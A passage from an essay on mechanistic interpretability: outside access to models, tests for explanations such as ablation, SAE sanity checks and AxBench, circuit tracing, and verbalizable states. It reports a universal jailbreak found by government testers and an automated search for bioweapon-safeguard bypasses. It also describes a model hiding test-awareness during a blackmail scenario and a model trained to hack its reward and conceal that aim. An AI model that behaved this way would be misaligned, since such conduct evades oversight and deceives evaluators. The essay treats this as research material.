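Access is a more serious limit. Outsiders can send text to a closed model and read its replies, but the developer keeps the weights. They can study how the model behaves, but they can't read its activations, switch off a neuron or train an SAE on it. To learn about the internals of the most capable closed models, they mostly have to rely on what the developers publish.

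Even official testers have trouble getting what they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Access to the model's internal states, which these tests did not require, would have been a much larger request.

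Outside access to models may be starting to improve. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December. If evaluators get access to activations, they could check a company's claims about what its models represent.

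Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run any kind of experiment on them. That let inneratom-ai check Goodfire's figures without permission. But developers often publish only the finished weights, without the training data or the copies saved during training, so outsiders can't study how a mechanism developed. Open models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, although the difference can be small. Transformer reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders.

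The largest open models are still difficult to use. At two bytes per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up four terabytes and would fill the memory of about 50 H100 chips. Few university groups have that much hardware, but a shared facility could keep one copy running and carry out experiments for many of them. Companies could offer similar access to closed models, letting approved researchers read and change activations without receiving the weights. The risks are that the results would help others build more capable models, and that someone with enough recorded activations could work out some of the weights.

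Shared access also makes it easier to catch selective reporting. OpenAI published images of what the neurons in several vision models respond to. Critics who looked at the images for neurons in a deep layer found them much less clear than the examples chosen for papers.

### How quickly models are replaced

Researchers have little time to study a model while it is still in wide use. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Methods and software carry over to new models, but descriptions of individual neurons may not. These descriptions are most likely to remain useful if the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, and even then researchers have to check them.

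In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to reduce risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. KTVU reports that on 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also called for the whole industry to slow down. Six weeks is a meaningful delay for a company in this market, but he had said that reliable diagnosis would probably take at least five years, and six weeks is about 2% of that.

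### Whether people are the bottleneck

By 2023, some critics were arguing that the scarcest resource in interpretability was human ideas. Software could record and ablate neurons, but a person had to think of a mechanism that might explain the results. Researchers therefore tended to choose tasks with algorithms that people can easily think of, such as modular addition. The critics pointed out that engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. They thought the field should prioritize automating the search for hypotheses.

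If a person needed ten minutes to describe one neuron, describing the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would take about 137 years of full-time work. If the model were replaced after three months, finishing in that time would take nearly 550 people, almost the whole technical AI safety workforce of 2025. A less demanding reply to the critics was that people could stay involved as long as their labour grew far more slowly than the network.

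In 2026, AI systems such as Goodfire's agents took over much of this work. Anthropic has gone further with natural language autoencoders, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. One module turns an activation vector into an English passage, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so a passage that leaves out something important should score badly. Researchers don't have to guess in advance what the vector might represent.

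Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. It refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about being tested, but the passages generated from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the method detected signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, though the model rarely mentioned this in writing.

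Tests of behaviour miss this kind of evidence. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in a passage is true. The first module could add plausible details that the second ignores, or use words in a way that the second can decode but a person would misunderstand.

Automation works best where success is easy to check. Anthropic also built a system that searches for ways around the company's biological-weapons safeguards and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the people had taken weeks or months. It is easy to check whether a jailbreak gets past a safeguard, but harder to check an explanation of a neural network, which can sound right and still be wrong.

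Faster AI research may not help interpretability catch up. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, in fields including AI, as soon as early 2027. Those systems would speed up both interpretability and capabilities research, the two sides of Amodei's race. They might help capabilities more, because developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than the quality of an explanation.

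### When more effort does not help

Interpretability research has already had a surge of funding before its methods were reliable. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the field received tens of millions of dollars after the early success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023. By 2024–2025, teams that mapped the same model were reporting different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

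If Cammarata is right that most neurons were readable, much of this effort went into separating things that were not mixed, and more funding would have produced larger dictionaries of the same kind. Access was also not much of an obstacle in his cat-and-car example, since InceptionV1 was public and anyone could have looked at the images again. A larger field might have included more people willing to look, but people are less likely to re-examine an example when everyone around them accepts the standard interpretation.

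GPT-2 is some evidence against the view that access and computing power are the main obstacles. Anyone has been able to download all its versions since 2019, and the smallest runs on an ordinary laptop, yet nobody can fully explain even that one. Too few people may have tried, since new models attract more attention. But those who tried would still need a way to tell whether an explanation is correct, especially when agents can write a million explanations in a week. If the tests are weak, a larger budget would mostly produce more explanations that researchers can't reliably check.

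## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

Nobody already knows how a large language model works, in the way that Jonas and Kording knew how their microprocessor worked, so researchers have to work out what an explanation predicts and then test the prediction. Some tests are much harder to pass than others, and recent studies have found that even explanations of a network that has learned nothing can do well on the most popular ones.

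### Examples and predicted activations

The easiest test is to collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and see whether they share a theme. This rules out descriptions that are plainly wrong, but the researcher usually chose the description by looking at the same texts, so they can be expected to fit it.

Activations are harder to predict in text that nobody used to write the feature's description. In a common version of this test, called fuzzing, software marks some tokens in a passage, and a language model judges from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

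Fuzzing doesn't test whether the rest of the network uses the feature. Averages over many features can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features. Of these, 990 have good descriptions, and each is active on 1% of tokens. The other ten make no sense, and each is active on half of all tokens. If we count every feature equally, the dictionary is 99% interpretable, but about a third of the features active on a typical token make no sense.

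### Ablation and compensation

Ablation is a stronger test because removing a part can show whether the network depends on it. But the rest of the network may compensate for the missing part, making an important part look unimportant.

Suppose an attention head, A, adds 3 to the score for a name, and a later head, B, adds 2 only when A's signal is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, and removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 3. Recording a normal run wouldn't reveal B's role either, because B adds nothing to the score while A's signal is present.

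In 2022 Wang and colleagues found backup heads like this in GPT-2 small. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. After the researchers removed those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

Normalisation can make a part look less important than it is, even when no other part takes over after its removal. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the residual stream in the direction for "John", and the rest of the stream has length 3 at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so after the model divides by the length, the reading for "John" is 4/5, or 0.8. Removing one neuron halves the signal but also shortens the vector to about 3.6, so the reading falls only to 0.55. An experimenter would see a drop of 31% instead of 50%.

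Researchers can measure a part's direct contribution to the output by removing it while holding all later parts, and the normalization divisor, at their values from the normal run. This misses what the part contributes through later parts, so researchers also need to measure how the output changes when later parts are allowed to change.

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the removed parts at their average activation.

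Compensation strengthens the view that networks are too complex to summarise part by part, because how much one part matters depends on what the others would do without it. It also fits the view that training never rewards readability, since the loss is the same whether or not a network has a backup for a computation.

### Activations from another input

Copying activations from a different input tests what a part of the network represents, as well as whether the network needs it. Suppose a model correctly answers (4 + 3) × 2 with 14, and a researcher thinks that certain neurons store the bracketed sum. The researcher runs the model on (1 + 5) × 3 and copies those neurons' activations into the first run. If the neurons store the sum, the model should compute 6 × 2 and answer 12. If they store the final result, it should answer 18, and if they don't matter, it should still answer 14.

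This is a much better test than ablation because a specific wrong answer is hard to get by accident. Researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and report how often the model gives the predicted answer. But someone who tries thousands of sets of neurons may find one that works on those pairs by luck, so the successful set should also work on new pairs.

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over whether such experiments can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, which would make the explanation misrepresent how the network usually works. Defenders of the method replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the model. Both sides may be right, because a researcher can control a model through a pathway it never uses on its own.

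The most demanding test is to predict behaviour on new kinds of input, especially behaviour that nobody would otherwise expect. Gao and colleagues did this when they predicted that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The result doesn't prove that the model averages a signal over all the preceding text, because a signal that faded with distance would cause the same mistake. Putting a long comment before a short nested list could distinguish these explanations, because it would dilute an average but leave the distance from the brackets unchanged.

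### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on the network having learned anything. They revised the paper in January 2026. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

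| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | They used the random weights from before training |
| Randomised | They replaced all weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except for embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding |

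Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 features active per token. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 described 100 randomly chosen features and then used the descriptions in the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed both versions' activations about equally well by several measures. The trained and random scores differed more in small models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

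The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network, the word "Gospel" still starts with the same embedding every time, and the random layers process it similarly. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on "Gospel", and a judge can easily predict when it fires. The description of the feature is correct, but the network has learned nothing about Gospels. In the control, the word is represented differently each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

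Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which the usual scores don't capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In random models, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers.

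Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, and they recommend routinely comparing results with random networks. They explicitly don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. They also leave open whether random networks only preserve patterns already in text or add some of their own. Chess may be different, since an earlier study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

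The study weakens some of the evidence for superposition but doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Readable SAE features had seemed to show that networks hold many concepts in overlapping directions. The study supports Cammarata's complaint about poor tools, but his own view needs the same kind of check. A neuron in a random network might also get a good description if it responds to one common word, so comparisons with random directions, like those of Tigges and colleagues, are essential.

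### SAEs that keep their random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small public model from Google, but restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed random, which largely fixed what would activate each feature. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

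| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, because editing changes the model's behaviour, which should make that test harder to pass by accident. But the directions in the third version can change more than "nearly random" suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. In a stream with 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore add a good deal of learned information to a direction that still counts as close to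 random.

The comparison does show that these scores can't establish that an SAE has found the network's own features. This is further evidence that interpretability tools are poor. It also weakens the view that the main problem is a lack of money, since larger SAEs with slightly better scores might be no better at finding those features.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues studied a case where researchers have perfect access to a very small network and can apply strict tests. Their network computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible circuit.

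Even a single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. To describe the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". It is an OR gate if 0.4 counts and an AND gate if it doesn't.

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.2 | "On" above 0.7 |
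|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the researcher chooses the lower threshold, the neuron computes OR, and if they choose the higher one, it computes AND. The descriptions of later neurons have to fit that choice, but often both choices lead to a consistent account of the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then took two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They tested these by swapping activations between inputs and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they differ on what the network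 computes along the way or where it does so.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second kind. Networks had fewer explanations when they had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

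The problem may be less severe in a language model, which has to do far more than four things. The XOR task is also an unusually hard case for these tests because it has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so researchers can't rule out an explanation by trying a new kind of input. In modular addition, an experiment can tell the Clock from the Pizza because they assign different scores to numbers on opposite sides of the circle. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its final layers alone.

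They suggest that a single true explanation may not always be necessary. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. If people only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. I would add that two explanations can give the same predictions for every input to the current network but different predictions about what will happen after further training changes some of the weights.

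This result weakens the view that more effort and access would be enough, because the researchers had complete access and searched exhaustively. Complexity wasn't the obstacle either, since each explanation was short.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can test whether an explanation is useful even when it is hard to show that it is true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using two Gemma models and 500 concepts for each of four layers. In the detection task, a method had to recognise text that contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers.

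A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scored 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
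| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The resulting direction beat the SAE features on both tasks, even though Wu and colleagues had taken the concepts from the SAE's own labels, which should have favoured SAEs.

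The two SAE rows show that poor labels caused much of the trouble with detection. Using labelled examples to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. It didn't improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to make the model produce it. The detection task also seems fairly easy, since counting words worked almost as well as the best methods.

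Smith and colleagues tried a more practical task, detecting harmful requests even when users disguise them. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises absent from the training prompts. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, for example because they only asked the model to repeat a text in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that used a few meaningful features might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

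A linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on an SAE's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE had apparently lost relevant information.

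SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for such flaws in data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they got similar results with simple methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

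These comparisons add to the evidence that the tools are poor and make it less likely that more spending on the same tools would close the gap. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the probe may have combined many concepts, and the SAE may have been correct not to find a single one.

### Replies to the negative results

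Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because its SAE features were badly labeled. They matched SAE features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", screened out unreliable matches, and kept the 50 best. With these labels, steering with SAE features scored almost as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

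This is good evidence that some features do what their labels describe. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, and the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, which may be harder. Prompting also did better on the new concepts. So the result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a researcher needs. It somewhat supports the view that the field needs more effort, since better labelling recovered much of the lost performance.

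Christopher Potts, who was dismissive of Cammarata's essay, is one of the researchers behind AxBench, but he defends the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues, much as Olah did, that networks should be easier to understand than living things, and points out that biologists haven't given up. He also rejects the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of another kind of language model.

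Potts concedes more on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found it by examining circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

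His defence is persuasive against the claim that the whole field is worthless, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is correct, because a method can improve a model even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, accepts something like this view. He wants researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks connected to safety, and gives an example from Anthropic in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can use such tasks to identify a useless method quickly, but they still need to test whether an explanation is true.

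### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network built to work in a known way. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a tool that converts a short, human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The program might sort a list or count how often each token occurs. Because researchers know which part of the network carries out each step, they can check whether the method recovers the program.

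Networks built from code are much tidier than trained ones. A method that fails on a network built from ten lines of code is unlikely to work on a language model, but a method that succeeds may still fail when thousands of tasks share the same neurons. Training a network on a known function is more realistic, but researchers then don't know which algorithm the network learned, so they can't check an explanation against it. Méloux and colleagues, for example, knew that their network computed XOR, but not how.

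Researchers can also invent the features rather than the program. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none despite reconstructing about two thirds of the variance.

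In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. They could miss most of the features and still reconstruct most of the variance because they recovered mostly the common ones, and the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations in this data.

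If real networks use superposition, this experiment supports Olah's worry that SAEs miss many rare features. It also shows again that the tools are weak even on data that fits their assumptions. The failure isn't inevitable, since Heap and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery in an easier experiment with a well-chosen sparsity penalty. But on a real model, nobody would know which penalty to choose.

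Researchers can check explanations of a full-sized model against a known answer if they train a hidden trait into it. In the exercise that Amodei described, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, using methods that included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not find it.

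This is weak evidence, since there were only four teams, but it supports the view that limited access holds people back. The result is less informative about explanations of the network's computation, because a team can find the hidden aim by searching the training documents without learning how the model works. To test interpretability itself, a study would have to give some teams the weights but not the documents, and give other teams neither.

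Such exercises should also include models with no hidden trait. If investigators report a hidden aim in eight out of ten altered models but also in seven out of ten unaltered ones, their reports barely distinguish the two groups. Investigators who know that something is wrong will keep looking until they find a suspicious feature, and a large dictionary almost always contains one.

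## Whether understanding the parts amounts to understanding the model

Even if the tests improve and every neuron in a large language model eventually has a correct label, people might still be unable to predict what the model will do with a particular request. They could look up what each neuron responds to, but a list of labels leaves out how the parts work together.

Most obviously, neuron labels leave out attention, so they don't explain why a head at one word copies information from a word ten sentences earlier. They also don't show what the rest of the model does with a neuron's output. A neuron that fires when the user is probably a child might make the model use simpler language, make it refuse to discuss alcohol, or have hardly any effect. David Bau of Northeastern University, interviewed by Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, thinks many questions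 about networks come down to what a network knows and what it uses, but labels mostly help with the question of what it knows.

### Harmless parts in combination

Two neurons that each look harmless can be dangerous together simply because their effects add up, as in Neel Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks. Suppose a model is choosing between refusing to send a confidential file, which has a score of 5, and sending it, which has a score of 0. One neuron adds 3 to the score for sending when the request is urgent, and another adds 3 when the request seems to come from a manager. Neither neuron alone changes the choice, but when both fire, sending scores 6 and the model sends the file.

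| Active neurons | Score for sending | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.7% |
| Urgency only | 3 | 12% |
| Manager only | 3 | 12% |
| Both | 6 | 73% |

Both labels are correct, and neither neuron alone makes the model likely to send the file. A researcher who thought to check this pair could work out the danger from the scores. Thinking to check it is hard because a large model has more than a trillion pairs of neurons, and the harmful combination may involve a dozen neurons in different layers.

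This is why Nanda, according to Hindustan Times, thinks a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. Partial knowledge is still useful for explaining common behaviour. But understanding 99% of the neurons doesn't rule out a harmful mechanism, because it could be in the other 1%. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood, which would be about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

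### Whether the map corrects itself

Cammarata expects the remaining neurons to become easier to explain as researchers label more of the network. He compares the process to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the crossing answers can be. He also expects larger models to help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone who looks for "deception" directly may not find it, because deceptive behaviour may arise from smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for.

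The weights help check a neuron's label by showing which earlier parts of the model drive it. A neuron labelled "ships" should mostly get its input from parts related to ships. If its strongest inputs come from neurons labelled "flour" and "ovens", at least one label is wrong or incomplete. In principle, the weights could also reveal Nanda's dangerous pair, since they show that two neurons push towards the same action even if nobody has seen them fire together.

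This is a good reason to label whole networks rather than a few interesting neurons. It doesn't answer Nanda completely, because labels that fit together can still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of consistent interpretations of one tiny network. A large model has more crossings, but some are misleading because they come only from interference between unrelated neurons. Unlike a crossword solver, who can count the empty squares, a researcher with a plausible label doesn't know whether the neuron does something else on text nobody has tried. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs.

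### Circuit tracing, step by step

Circuit tracing is the best-known method for showing how parts of a language model work together on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced it on an 18-layer model. The method replaces the MLP blocks with a more readable substitute, then follows influences through it.

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

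f(k) = ReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) f(1) + W_dec(2→l) f(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) f(l)

Here x(k) is the input to the MLP block in layer k, f(k) is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ(l) is the reconstructed output of the block in layer l. The W's are tables of learned weights, and this sketch leaves out the constants. If a model carries the same information through six layers, one feature can represent all six steps, which makes the explanation shorter.

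The researchers then replace the real MLP outputs with the reconstructions. The resulting "replacement model" is only a rough copy of the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a replacement model for GPT-2 small that has 589,824 features across 12 layers and a token accuracy of 59%, which apparently means that its top prediction matched GPT-2's on 59% of tokens. An explanation of the replacement model could therefore be a poor explanation of GPT-2.

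To deal with this, the researchers choose one prompt and calculate what the transcoder gets wrong on it:

error = real MLP output − reconstructed output

They add these errors back at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, as *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains. The substitute then gives exactly the same answer as the original model. Because the errors supply whatever the features miss, this match isn't evidence that the features are right.

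With these values frozen, the features' effects on one another simply add up. For two features, a source and a target,

influence = source's activation × (what the source writes · what the target reads)

If two features are at different tokens, the calculation also includes how the frozen attention heads carry information between them. Suppose a target feature gets an input of 10, with 5 from one feature, 2 from another and 3 from error terms. The features account for 70%, and the other 30% comes from something the transcoder failed to capture. The method measures the size of this missing part but doesn't show what it does.

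A graph of all these influences runs from the input tokens through the features and errors to the possible next tokens. The researchers remove the weakest connections, label the remaining features, and often group similar ones. They then test the graph by changing some features in the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The public tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, can do both the tracing and these tests.

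### One traced sentence

Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11, because wars end after they begin. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

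The graph for this sentence mostly runs from the end of "1711" to the final token, as expected. The feature that most influences the answer "18" is in layer 8 and fires most strongly on later years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals. Another feature promotes numbers above roughly 15 and also fires before large prices and percentages. The method thus found relevant parts without the original study's laborious experiments.

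Other features were less expected. One promotes even numbers after an odd starting year and fires most strongly before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another is the 14th most influential of 137 features but promotes small numbers, which seems the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. The layer 8 feature hardly responded to the change and favoured years above 60 throughout, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues described depended on the starting year much more systematically.

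Goodfire is unsure why the results differ. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the features using a single sentence, and a feature can matter for 1711 without being part of a general rule. The calculation also ignored how features interact to affect the output. A convincing graph for 1711 would have misled anyone who used it to predict the answer for 1790.

Circuit tracing also fails on many prompts. Only about 25% lead to satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas, a set of notes on Anthropic's work. The researchers themselves judged what was satisfying, so the share of graphs that would pass a strict test may be smaller. According to the notes, graphs are also hard to read when a feature's function is to prevent an output.

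Freezing the attention patterns also leaves a gap, because the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by explaining the patterns in terms of pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens the head connects. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, worked together to replicate and extend the method.

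Circuit tracing shows that researchers can sometimes connect readable parts into an explanation of how a model produced a whole answer. But each explanation covers one prompt, and nobody has worked out how to join thousands of them into a description of the model.

### States that a model can put into words

Researchers can sometimes find out what a model is representing without tracing anything. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. The model's ability to write may be enough to translate these states for a person, even without a complete list of the model's features.

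In Patchscopes, a method introduced in 2024, a researcher copies an activation vector from one run of a model into a second run, where the prompt is a request to describe whatever is at that position. If the vector came from a sentence about the Titanic, the output might be "a ship that sank". Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do something similar with modules trained for the purpose.

Such methods are most useful when a model's written answer leaves something out. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. The model wrote only the five numbers, so its answer did not show whether it had followed the second instruction. Any evidence would have to come from its layers, which the researchers were monitoring.

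This work supports the view that a partial reading can be worthwhile, but it covers only what a model can express, and models don't always describe their own computation correctly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Inside the model, though, one group of features had estimated the sum while another had computed its last digit.

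Similarly, the model might be unable to describe a harmful combination of neurons in words, or might represent no plan at all until the last few layers. Researchers can check a verbal description of an internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match, but they can't do this for a state that the method never described.

### How much of a model people understand

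Published figures for how well researchers understand language models range from less than 0.01% to about 90%, but each is a share of something different.

| Figure | Source | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.01% | Jacob Hilton | The inner workings of top models |
| About 25% | Knowledge Atlas | Prompts for which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight |
| 59% | Goodfire | Tokens that a replacement for GPT-2 small predicted correctly |
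| 73% | Tigges and colleagues | Repairable damage that simulated strong activations undid |
| About 90% | Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job |

Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave his figure in response to Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, he also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The figure is best read as a judgement of scale, since there is no agreed unit for measuring "inner workings".

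Cammarata's figure measures whether a neuron has one main job, not whether anyone knows how the network uses it. The 73% from Tigges and colleagues relates more closely to the model's behaviour, but it concerns repairing one neuron at a time while the rest of the model works normally. If researchers replaced every neuron with a simulation, the errors would build up from layer to layer.

A very high figure and a very low one could both be right. Suppose 90% of labels are correct, and explaining an answer requires correct labels for every neuron that contributes to it. If the errors are independent, an explanation that uses ten neurons is completely correct 35% of the time, and one that uses 100 neurons about 0.003% of the time. Hilton didn't reach his figure this way, and an explanation can still be good with a few wrong labels. But the calculation shows why the share of readable neurons is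 a poor guide to the share of behaviour that people can explain.

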